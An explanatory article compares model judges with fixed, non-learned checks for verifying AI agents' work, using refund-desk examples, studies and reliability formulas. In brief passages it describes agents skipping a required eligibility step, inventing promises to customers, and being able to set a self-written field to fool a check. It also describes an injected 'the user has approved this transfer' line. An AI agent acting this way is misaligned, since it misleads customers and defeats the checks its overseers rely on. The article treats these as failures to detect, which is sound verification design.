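# Choosing between another model call and a non-learned verifier in agent pipelines

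## The two ways to check an agent's work

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for instance to look up an order, edit a file or issue a payment. Language models make mistakes, so builders check their output in one of two ways. They can make another call to a language model, with an instruction to look for faults, or they can run a non-learned program, such as a compiler, a database query or a test suite, that applies rules set in advance. The two methods differ in cost, in the errors they miss and in the record they leave of why an output was accepted.

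To see the difference, suppose a company requires its support agent to confirm that an order is eligible before issuing a refund. The agent skips that step and calls the refund tool. The order happens to be eligible, the amount is right, and the customer gets an accurate reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk that produces runs like this one and applies several checks to the same recorded runs.

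One check was a language model with 14 billion parameters. It received the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and returned a verdict, a fault type, a stated confidence and its reasons. It flagged the faulty run, but it also flagged the matching run in which the agent had confirmed eligibility, because the two replies were identical. It raised 33 false alarms across 100 correct runs.

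The other check was a program that applied eight rules to the recorded tool calls. It reported a violation at the refund step in all 50 runs that lacked the eligibility check and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

The comparison is uneven because the program had the whole record and the judge had only two short texts. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it also caught all 50 and flagged no correct run. The information a check receives can therefore matter as much as the type of check. In 50 other runs, the reply contained an invented promise to the customer. The program passed all of them because none of its rules covers the text of the reply, and the step-by-step judge caught only nine. All the faults were planted and the models were small. The test included only 100 correct runs, so a check that raised no false alarms could still have a true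 false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%.

### Pipelines, checks and their errors

An *agent pipeline* is a sequence of language-model calls and tool calls that carries out a task, with program code that determines what runs next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, where code fixes the path in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own steps. Even in an agent, ordinary code executes each tool call the model proposes, so a check in that code can stop the call.

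A *fixed check* is a non-learned verifier, a program whose verdict follows from written rules. A *model judge* is a separate language-model call that returns a verdict on another call's output. In a *self-check*, a model reviews its own output, with or without tools. A model judge can closely resemble a self-check. In *VReAct*, an agent design with built-in checking, Afoud and Wu (2026) used one small model both to do the work and to judge it. They attributed the judge's weakness to blind spots that the two roles shared, in line with earlier findings on self-correction.

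The two kinds of check return different verdicts. In OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a scoring service that the company is now retiring, a string check compares an output with a reference and returns 1 or 0. A model grader returns a number and a list of reasoning steps, and the builder picks the threshold that counts as a pass. The reasoning steps are useful to a person reading the log, but Mohammadi notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. A fixed check can give reasons too. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) places a program in front of every tool call that changes a customer's account. The program returns "allow", "revise" or "block", and with "revise" the agent also gets the rule that the call broke, for example that a refund must go to a payment method on record.

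Either kind of check can pass work that is wrong (a *false acceptance*) or fail work that is right (a *false rejection*). The counts in the table are for Mohammadi's reply-only judge, on 100 correct runs and 300 faulty runs of six types.

| | The work is right | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | correct acceptance: 67 | false acceptance: 116 |
| **The check fails it** | false rejection: 33 | correct rejection: 184 |

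On the same 400 runs, the eight-rule program made 100 false acceptances and no false rejections. The share of wrong outputs that a check flags is its *catch rate*. The judge's was 61% and the program's was 67%, so the two look similar on that measure alone. But a catch rate means little without the number of false rejections. A smaller model in the same study, with 8 billion parameters, had a catch rate of 99% but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its verdict carried almost no information.

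Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection does more harm depends on the task. When a check at the refund desk wrongly accepts the agent's work, the company may pay money it did not owe, or the agent may skip a safeguard that will matter next time. A false rejection keeps a customer waiting or makes the agent redo correct work.

### The kinds of fixed check

Most fixed checks in agent pipelines fall into five kinds. Each settles a narrow question and has a prerequisite.

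| Fixed check | Question it settles | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Is this valid code, and do its parts fit together by type? | Source code in a language with such a tool, and the libraries the code uses |
| Schema validator | Does this data have the required fields, with values of the permitted form? | A written schema |
| Lookup | Does this value match the record? | A trustworthy record, access to it, and a key to find the right entry |
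| Test | Does the program give the expected result on these inputs? | Code that runs, a stable environment, chosen inputs and known results |
| Proof checker | Does this proof establish this statement under the stated rules? | The statement and the complete proof, both in a formal language |

The choice often depends on the right-hand column. Every fixed check needs a *specification*, a written statement of what counts as correct. A programming language already comes with much of one, so a compiler is ready to use on the first day. For a test suite, someone must first work out what the results should be. The tone of an apology may have no specification that a program could apply, so a model judge is better suited to checking it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from January 2026, describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy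 to debug, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended output, but they cost more, vary between runs and need calibration against human graders.

### Repeatable does not mean correct

A fixed check that depends only on its input gives the same verdict every time, but Afoud and Wu point out that this doesn't make the verdict correct. The check passes any error its rule doesn't cover. In their pilot of 47 runs of a question-answering agent, the model once returned a row of dots instead of an answer. All seven of the agent's answer checks passed it because none had a rule for placeholders, but a model judge caught it. Adding an eighth rule to catch this error took three lines of code.

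A rule strict enough to catch a missed error may also reject any correct way of doing the task that its writer did not foresee. The eight rules at Mohammadi's refund desk missed all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy, because no rule fixed the sequence of tools. A ninth rule that fixed the sequence caught all 50 and flagged no correct run, but the correct runs all came from one script. When a live agent worked the same desk, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight had passed.

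Tests have the same weakness. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, which found tests that required a script to be at a file path the task had never specified, so an agent could follow every instruction and still fail. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had planned for, but the test marked it as a failure.

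Sometimes the check itself has a bug. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) examined a one-page checker from LEDA, a software library of algorithms. The checker was meant to confirm matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph no two of which share an endpoint, but the paper showed that it never tested whether the edges belonged to the graph. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) reports a simpler bug in its own software, which ran a proof checker and searched the output for the word "VERIFIED". The proof checker reports failure as "NOT VERIFIED", which contains that word, so every failed proof would have counted as a success.

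Not every fixed check is repeatable. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the code, usually because the result depends on timing, a network connection or something an earlier test left behind. A lookup changes its answer when the record changes. Model judges can be more consistent than their reputation suggests. With random sampling switched off, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same verdict, confidence and reasons on all 151 pairs of runs where the reply was the same. But its results changed after an update to the software that runs the model. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of runs in August, depending on the type, and between 20% and 26% in October with the same prompt.

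### Where the idea comes from

*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) pointed out that software testing assumes an oracle, meaning some way to decide whether a given output is right. Many programs have no oracle, or have one that takes too much effort to be practical. Researchers call this the test oracle problem. Agents raise the same problem whenever they produce something for which nobody has written down the right answer, and a model judge acts as a fallible oracle in such cases.

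Proving that a program is right on every input is hard, so Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, asked for a second program that checks the first on each input as it comes. As *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes it, the checker runs after the program and either certifies the result or declares the program buggy. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, define a checker by two guarantees that must each hold with high probability. It answers "correct" on any input when the program is correct, which limits false rejections, and "incorrect" when the program is not, which limits false acceptances. Checking can take longer than the original computation, as with Blum and Kannan's check for the rank of a matrix, which reruns the program on altered inputs.

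*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applied this arrangement to language models. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics are programs that test correctness by checking that each action is possible when it is due, that the timing works and that there are enough resources. Soft critics assess style and preference, and may be language models. If the plan fails a hard critic, a controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop accepts a plan only when it passes every hard critic, so any guarantee on the result comes only from the hard critics.

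The claim in the paper's title rests on scores from GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which are no guide to the models of late 2026, but the argument about guarantees does not depend on those scores. In one experiment, a model planned how to restack blocks, and a plan validator sent back its objections for up to 15 rounds. The model solved 82% of the problems, but only about 10% when the names of the objects and actions were disguised. In both versions, every plan that came out of the loop had passed the validator and was correct according to the validator's description of the task. A weak model paired with a sound verifier produces few answers, but those answers meet the specification. A stronger model produces more answers, but an error in the specification gets through whichever model is used.

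### The choice

A builder therefore has to decide, for each requirement, whether to write a fixed check, add another model call, or leave the requirement unchecked. The choice depends on whether a specification exists or is worth writing, how often each check errs and how serious its errors are, and whether someone will later need to see why an output passed.

In practice, pipelines often use both checks, one after the other. Anthropic gives the example of evaluating an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code confirms that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, while a model judge scores the reply for empathy and clarity. Afoud and Wu run the fixed checks first and call the judge only on outputs that pass, which avoids paying for a model call on an output that a free rule would have rejected.

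A single decision can also combine a model call with non-learned checks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate for customer-service agents in which a model reviewer answers a list of yes-or-no questions about a proposed tool call. A line of code combines the answers into a decision, and a separate function looks for policy violations that the customer's records prove. A language model wrote both pieces of code from the company's policy. They run as fixed checks, but their accuracy depends on how well that model interpreted the policy.

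## Splitting a requirement into conditions

Companies often write a requirement as one sentence that covers several things. A refund policy might say, "Refund an order only within 30 days, only if the item is defective and never for more than the customer paid, and send an accurate and courteous reply." No single check suits the whole sentence, so a builder can split it into *conditions*, parts that can pass or fail separately, and choose a check for each.

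The procedure starts with writing the requirement down in full, including points so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as that the order has to exist. For each condition, the builder then asks three questions:

1. Can a fixed procedure work out the answer from stated facts, without interpretation?
2. Will those facts be available when the check runs?
3. Could the agent have written those facts itself?

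A condition suits a fixed check when a fixed procedure can decide it and the facts that procedure needs are available and outside the agent's control. If no such procedure exists, the condition needs a model judge or a person. If the facts are missing or under the agent's control, the builder has to find another source for them, run the check later or fall back on a judge.

Writing down the requirements is an easy step to skip. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave securely and safely in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Of these benchmarks, 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

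Code can enforce much of a written policy. The same study classified the requirements of three agents by hand and counted 93 of 126 (74%) as enforceable by code. The share ranged from 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant, whose policy a language model had written for the study. Most of the requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps or common sense. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, contains both kinds of requirement. It requires the agent to identify each customer by email or by name and zip code, which code can confirm, but it also forbids "subjective recommendations or comments", which takes interpretation to check.

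A language model can draft the list of conditions, but someone should compare the draft with the original requirement. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that models frequently add conditions that are not in the task. Drafts also contain overlapping conditions, so one mistake by the agent counts as several failures. The paper recommends drafting the conditions from the task alone, because a model that can see the agent's work tends to fit the conditions to it.

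### The refund example

The refund policy, with its unstated parts added, splits into seven conditions.

| Condition | Facts needed | Source of the facts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund call is well formed | The call and the tool's schema | The agent and the developer | Schema validator |
| The order exists | The order's entry | Order system | Lookup |
| The amount is no more than the customer paid | Payments and earlier refunds on the order | Payment system | Lookup and comparison |
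| The request came within 30 days | Delivery date and time of the request | Order system and server clock | Date arithmetic |
| The item is defective | Description, photos, perhaps an inspection | Customer and warehouse | Model judge or person |
| The reply is accurate | The reply and the refund record | The agent and the payment system | Fixed check for figures, model judge for the rest |
| The reply is courteous | The reply | The agent | Model judge |

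The agent wrote the refund call, but the check in the first row can still use it because the call is what is being tested. The second row contains another, unstated condition. An order can exist but belong to somebody else, so the lookup should also confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer.

Before a program can check the 30-day limit, the company has to decide whether the period runs from purchase or delivery, whether the last day counts, and whether the clock stops at the customer's first message or at the refund. Programmers who make such choices on their own can reach very different results. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce speed limits on the same hour of driving data. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, partly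 because the law did not specify whether a run of such readings was one offence or many.

The same problem arose in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into code, with an airline's rule that customers must confirm changes. An unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the changes it attempted if every change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover a batch.

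"Defective" is harder to check because there is no agreed procedure for deciding it. If a customer writes that a kettle "takes ages to boil", someone has to decide whether it is faulty or just slow. Lawyers would call "defective" a standard rather than a rule. The content of a rule is decided before anyone acts, while a judge decides the content of a standard when applying it to what someone did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) points out that rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

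In these terms, the 30-day limit is a rule and "defective" is a standard. Code can check a condition once someone has decided what it means, however tedious the check is. Deciding whether a reply is rude still takes judgment, even though a person may do it at a glance. A condition that comes up thousands of times a day is a good candidate for turning into a rule.

The company could, for example, define "defective" as "the warehouse has recorded a fault code from this list". A lookup could check this, but it would have to run after the item comes back. The company would also refuse customers whose item has a fault that isn't on the list. Hong and colleagues give a similar example from an airline whose agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to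 enforce, but it would turn away a customer who asks for "some money back".

The requirement that the reply be accurate can be split again. Code can compare the amount in the reply with the payment record if it can find the amount in the text. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 744 narrow checks with code and with a language model in *VAmoS Part Deux*, a test of voice agents for a utility company. The two methods agreed on 99.1% of the checks. The team reviewed the disagreements, along with those between the code and a second model, and found the models right in seven cases and the code right in eight. The code's errors all came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity, while the models missed evidence or gave inconsistent verdicts. The high agreement doesn't prove that either method was accurate, since both could make the same mistake.

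A builder can avoid the parsing by using a template, in which code inserts the amount from the payment record into a fixed sentence. A model judge then needs to check only the free text for courtesy and invented promises.

### Missing facts and attested fields

Which check works better can depend on what information each can access. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of software environments for testing agents that operate a computer, people scored 120 completed tasks against a checklist. A program working from the same checklist agreed with their verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. The program could read the final state of each application directly, whereas the judge had to infer it from screenshots.

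A record can also be available but incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice an answer that cites an outdated internet standard. They deleted half the entries from a record of 48 replacements, so that a lookup would pass all 24 of the affected answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 when it received only the texts of the old and new standards. It caught one when it also received the incomplete record, which listed the old standards as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. A judge placed after an incomplete lookup may therefore repeat the lookup's mistakes. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped three of the four models catch most of the errors they had missed because of it, but also brought back false alarms.

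If the payment record leaves out refunds issued by phone, a customer at the refund desk could collect twice. The builder needs to know what the record omits before relying on a lookup.

The third question is who wrote the facts that the check relies on. An *attested field* is a data field written by infrastructure that the agent cannot alter, such as a server's timestamp or a payment processor's entry. Suppose the refund tool has an argument called "eligibility_confirmed" and the check requires it to be true. The agent writes this argument itself, so it could skip the eligibility step, set the argument to true, and still pass the check. A better check would look for the eligibility call in the tool log, which the agent cannot edit.

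The program that Yu and colleagues place in front of tool calls follows this principle. It takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. If an attacker hides the words "the user has approved this transfer" in a document and the agent repeats them, the program does not count them as approval.

A customer's message is good evidence of what the customer said, but what they said may still be false. In one run that Uddin and colleagues describe, a customer returned a tablet and asked for the $989.70 to be refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agreed and the customer confirmed. The program that checks tool calls rejected the refund because the order record showed payment by gift card, and the policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The customer's "yes" was enough to establish confirmation, but the order record was needed to determine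 where the money could go.

### Sending a condition to the wrong check

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, describes two errors in assigning conditions. One, which Rhodes calls *over-claiming*, is giving code a condition that takes judgment to decide. In Rhodes's example, a firm has three business days to disclose any material conflict of interest. Code can't decide whether a conflict is material. It can test only something simpler, such as whether the disclosure mentions a conflict, and it will pass every disclosure that does. The log then shows a pass even though nobody assessed whether the conflict was material. The error is hard to notice because the pass looks like any other, and nothing prompts a person to look at the case.

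The opposite error, *under-claiming*, is to give arithmetic to a model. Checking the three-day deadline means comparing two dates, so a model call adds a chance of error and a cost, which the next section calculates. This error is easier to spot because the calls appear on the bill.

The voice-agent comparison suggests that the added error can be small when the check is explicit, but the error also depends on the model. Yu and colleagues compared their program with a model that read the conversation before each change to an airline booking. Task success rates were similar, but the model needed 347 calls across 250 simulated conversations, while the program needed none. When they used a locally run model instead, its success rate was significantly lower than the program's.

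A requirement is properly checked only if each of its conditions is assigned to a suitable check, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of conditions. If each of the seven refund conditions had a 95% chance of being assigned correctly, and the errors were independent, the chance of assigning all seven correctly would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

Even when code is the right choice, it can encode the condition incorrectly. In a telecom policy that Yu and colleagues used during development, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are needed. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded conversations where the agent had succeeded.

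### Can a model sort the conditions?

A team with a few dozen conditions can sort them by hand. For benchmarks, Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, recommend a similar division, using rules to check properties such as valid syntax and judges to assess narrowly defined subjective ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) automates part of the work. Models draft the criteria and mark which ones a program can check, choosing only from a short list of programs permitted for that type of task.

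Sorting by hand becomes impractical when a regulator issues thousands of rules. Rhodes therefore tested whether language models can do the sorting, using 832 conditions from six collections. Two collections contained clear cases, one of instructions that a program can verify and one of open-ended questions. The third came from the EU AI Act and the fourth from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. The fifth was synthetic, and the sixth was the rule set of a deployed credit agent.

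Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled each condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure applied to stated facts would give the exact answer, and "judgment" otherwise. Repeated runs with different wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

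A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 regulatory conditions decidable, and Llama labeled 145. They gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53.2%. Two models that assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 41.8%, so kappa is (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

Pairs scored 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text and 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases. The models erred in different directions on regulatory text. GPT-4o labelled 74% of the decidable conditions as judgment, while Llama labelled 37% of the judgment conditions as decidable.

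All four models leaned towards code on the credit agent's rules. GPT-4o, the most cautious on regulation, was the least cautious here and called 71% of the judgment conditions decidable, compared with 62% for Sonnet, 46% for Llama and 29% for Opus. Rhodes attributes this to such rules naming fields like "customer_consent_logged", which makes a question about consent seem like a lookup.

More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Given a decision procedure and eight correct worked examples, the models became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed, but only 57.7% of those unanimous labels were correct. Labeling all 71 conditions "decidable" would have been correct 74.6% of the time. With a different set of eight correct examples, the models became unanimous on a somewhat different group of conditions, and 75.9% of those labels were correct.

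These accuracy figures depend on reference labels that another language model assigned to the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa between 0.34 and 0.48), but this time they all tended towards cautious answers.

The credit agent's rule set has only 73 conditions, and 24 of them counted as judgment. Under its own grading scheme, 20 of those 24 needed both code and a judge. If those 20 counted as decidable, only four judgment conditions would remain, so the percentages are much less certain than the general tendency. Several of the models are also old. Rhodes later added a reasoning model, which classified 92% of the agent's judgment conditions as decidable, but it had only 14 billion parameters. The results are a reason to test a current model before trusting it to sort conditions,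 but they do not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### The COVER algorithm

Rhodes's alternative is COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify". It uses the models' labels only to nominate conditions for code, then tests a check for each one:

1. Several models label the condition. COVER first takes the conditions that all of them call decidable, and tries the others if the budget allows.
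2. It generates a check with named slots for the facts and a rule that combines them. A model fills the slots from the record of the agent's actions, and code applies the rule.
3. The structure gate rejects a check that simply returns the value of one slot.
4. The groundedness gate requires a set share of the slots to come from attested fields.
5. The sensitivity gate changes the value of a slot and requires the verdict to change in at least one record.
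6. The invariance gate rewords the records with fixed templates and requires the verdict to stay the same in a set share of them.
7. If the check passes all four gates, it replaces the model judge for that condition. Otherwise the condition stays with the judge. A condition also goes to the judge if a needed field is missing or the check crashes.

The 30-day limit should pass the gates. Its slots are the attested delivery date and the attested time of the request, and the rule subtracts one from the other. Moving the delivery date back far enough changes the verdict, but rewording the record does not. A check for "defective" with the single slot "item_is_defective" would fail the structure gate, because whoever fills the slot makes the whole judgment. A check that reads "eligibility_confirmed" would fail the groundedness gate, because the agent writes that field.

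Rhodes had first tried a simpler test that compared each generated check with a reference judge (another language model) on sample cases. If the two always agreed, the condition went to code. Of 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, 43 passed, and 79.1% of those were decidable. That share was raised by 16 conditions on which the judge gave the same verdict in every case, so a check could match it by always returning that verdict. All 16 happened to be decidable. Of the other 27, 66.7% were decidable, compared with 62.2% of the group they came from, so the test did little better than picking at random.

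The test failed because it measures whether code can reproduce the judge's verdicts, which it can do even when those verdicts are wrong. For example, if the code and the judge both pass exactly the disclosures that contain the word "conflict", they agree perfectly, but neither has assessed whether the conflict was material. Requiring closer agreement only selects code that reproduces more of the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

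Rhodes tested COVER's gates on the credit agent's 73 conditions with 36 synthetic records of agent actions.

| Method | Judge calls removed | Conditions sent to code | Wrongly sent to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four models agree | 72.6% | 53 | 9 |
| All four models agree | 56.2% | 41 | 7 |
| COVER's gates | 27.4% | 20 | 3 |

The gates rejected five of the seven conditions that the unanimous models had wrongly sent to code. But they also sent less than half as many conditions to code, and the error rate among those was similar, at 15% compared with 17%. On the half of the conditions that Rhodes held out for a final test, the gates were wrong on one of 10 and the unanimous models on two of 19. In this small test, COVER reduced errors mainly by leaving more conditions to the judge.

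Rewording the record doesn't expose some judgments, because a model can make them consistently. One check depended on a slot called "agent_gave_restructuring_advice". Deciding what counts as advice takes judgment, but the model filled the slot the same way every time the record was reworded. Rhodes also filled each slot five times and measured how often the answers matched, but this separated decidable conditions from judgments no better than chance.

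A check can also pass every gate while testing only part of its condition. One of the credit agent's obligations contained three duties, and the generated check tested only one. None of the gates can detect this, so a person has to split such an obligation into separate duties before COVER generates a check.

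## Calculating whether a check is worth running

Even the right kind of check for a condition can make the agent worse. If a judge flags a correct refund, the agent may break it while trying to repair it. A check that does no harm can still cost more than the errors it prevents. A builder can estimate both effects before deploying the check.

### The reliability of a checked step

Suppose an agent performs one step, a check examines the result, and the agent tries once to repair anything the check flags. Five rates determine how often the step ends up right:

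- *p* is the initial accuracy, the chance that the step is right before any check.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check flags.
- *r* is the fix rate, the share of flagged wrong outputs that the next attempt repairs.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that the check flags by mistake.
- *b* is the breakage rate, the share of those wrongly flagged outputs that the attempted repair damages.

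An output that starts right stays right unless the check flags it and the repair damages it, which happens with probability fb. This leaves p(1 − fb). An output that starts wrong becomes right only if the check catches it and the repair works, which adds (1 − p)cr. The reliability of the checked step is the sum:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Dastidar (2026) derives this formula in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* as part of a company's evaluation of its own AI business analyst, an agent for general office work.

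The table applies this calculation to 10,000 refunds by an agent that is right 90% of the time. All the rates are illustrative. The fixed check catches half as many errors as the judge, but it raises no false alarms, and repairs succeed more often because its error message includes the broken rule.

| | Model judge | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Fix rate *r* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
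| False-flag rate *f* | 0.10 | 0 |
| Breakage rate *b* | 0.30 | does not apply |
| Wrong refunds repaired (of 1,000) | 300 | 225 |
| Right refunds damaged (of 9,000) | 270 | 0 |
| Right at the end (of 10,000) | 9,030 | 9,225 |

The judge repairs more wrong refunds than the fixed check, but it also prompts repairs to refunds that were already right, which cancels nearly all of the gain from those repairs. Reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.903 with the judge and to 0.9225 with the fixed check.

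Small differences grow when a task has many steps. If ten steps must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing correctly is p¹⁰. That is about 35% with no check, 36% with the judge at every step and 45% with the fixed check. Real steps are rarely independent, since one misread order number can spoil every later step. Dastidar presents the larger benefit on longer chains as a prediction that has not yet been tested with the company's data.

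The fix rate, r, is easy to overlook, but if nothing useful happens after a flag, r is zero and the catch rate contributes nothing. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Because the sample leaves out any run that a flag rescued, it can't give a typical fix rate, but it does show that flags often don't lead to a fix.

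### When a check starts to do harm

A check improves reliability only if it repairs more outputs than it damages:

(1 − p)cr > pfb

The two effects cancel when the agent's accuracy p equals cr / (cr + fb). For the illustrative judge, this is 0.30 / 0.33, or about 0.909, so an agent with higher accuracy does better without this judge.

| Accuracy before the check | With the judge | With the fixed check |
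|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.613 |
| 0.70 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| 0.90 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
| 0.99 | 0.963 | 0.992 |

When the agent's accuracy is below about 0.71, the judge is the better of the two, because there are more errors to catch and fewer right answers to spoil. At 0.99, it damages about ten outputs for each one it repairs. A team that added this judge to a weak agent should therefore measure again after upgrading the agent's model, because the judge may now do more harm than good.

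The condition depends only on the products cr and fb, so a builder can measure those directly. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls them the recovery rate and the harm rate. When Llama-3.1-70B reviewed its own answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 35% of its errors and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 87%. Llama started at 89%, so its accuracy fell.

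A check can never reduce reliability if its false-flag rate, f, is exactly zero, but a test can't establish that it is. If the illustrative fixed check had the judge's breakage rate and a false-flag rate of 3.6%, the upper limit for Mohammadi's eight-rule program, it would reduce reliability when accuracy was above about 95%.

Some pipelines discard flagged work without trying to repair it. This sets r to 0 and b to 1 in the formula, so reliability can only fall. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports such a case from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt each, but only 25.1% when a model judge discarded the fixes it scored below 0.5. These figures count a discarded fix as a failure, the same as a wrong one. Discarding may still be sensible if a wrong fix does more damage than no fix.

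### What a pass is worth

The formula so far describes all outputs. Someone looking at a single output that passed wants to know how likely it is to be right. Let *s* be the chance that right work passes (1 − f) and *q* the chance that wrong work passes (1 − c). Bayes' rule gives:

P(right | passed) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

At an accuracy of 0.90, 95% of the outputs that pass the illustrative judge are right, compared with 93% of those that pass the fixed check, because the judge misses fewer errors. But only 40% of the outputs the judge flags are wrong, whereas everything the fixed check flags is wrong. In this example, the judge is therefore better for deciding which outputs to trust, and the fixed check is better for deciding which ones to redo.

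The value of a pass also depends on how accurate the agent that produced the work is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, proves that passed work is more likely to be wrong when the producer is weaker, even if the check stays the same. If a check passes all correct work and 10% of wrong work, 99% of the passed work is correct when the agent's accuracy is 90%, compared with 81% when its accuracy is 30%.

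How often a judge's flags are right also depends on the share of runs that are faulty. In Mohammadi's test, three-quarters of the runs were faulty. If only 10% were faulty, a judge with the reply-only judge's error rates would be wrong about five of every six runs it flagged.

### Resampling until something passes

When a check rejects an output, the simplest response is *resampling*, which means discarding the output and having the agent start again until one passes. If the check sometimes passes wrong work, resampling can improve a weak agent's results only up to a limit, however many attempts it makes.

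An attempt can be right and pass, with probability ps, be wrong and pass, with probability (1 − p)q, or be rejected, in which case the agent tries again. Because these probabilities are the same on every attempt, the accepted work is right with probability ps / (ps + (1 − p)q) regardless of which attempt passed. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that one passes but does not make the accepted work more likely to be right.

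For an agent with p = 0.3 and a check with s = 1 and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts right work | Accepts wrong work | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 3 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| No limit | 81% | 19% | 0% |

Resampling has raised success from 30% to 81%, but it has also raised the share of tasks where wrong work is accepted from 7% to 19%. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt beats this agent no matter how many attempts the agent gets.

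Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit and tested it on two collections of short Python problems. For each problem, they let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

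Stroebl and colleagues also found that work accepted on later attempts is less likely to be correct. The calculation above assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, an agent solves the easy tasks in the first attempt or two, and the tasks still open are mostly ones it can't do. Their model of Llama 3.1 8B treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The check passes every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third.

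Suppose that accepting wrong work does *k* times as much harm as accepting right work does good. Another attempt is then worth making only if work that passes the check on that attempt would be right with probability above k / (1 + k). If k is 4, the threshold is 80%, so the agent in this model should try once and then give up. If k is 10, the threshold is 91% and the agent should not try at all. In experiments with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer when k was 4, even if computing was free.

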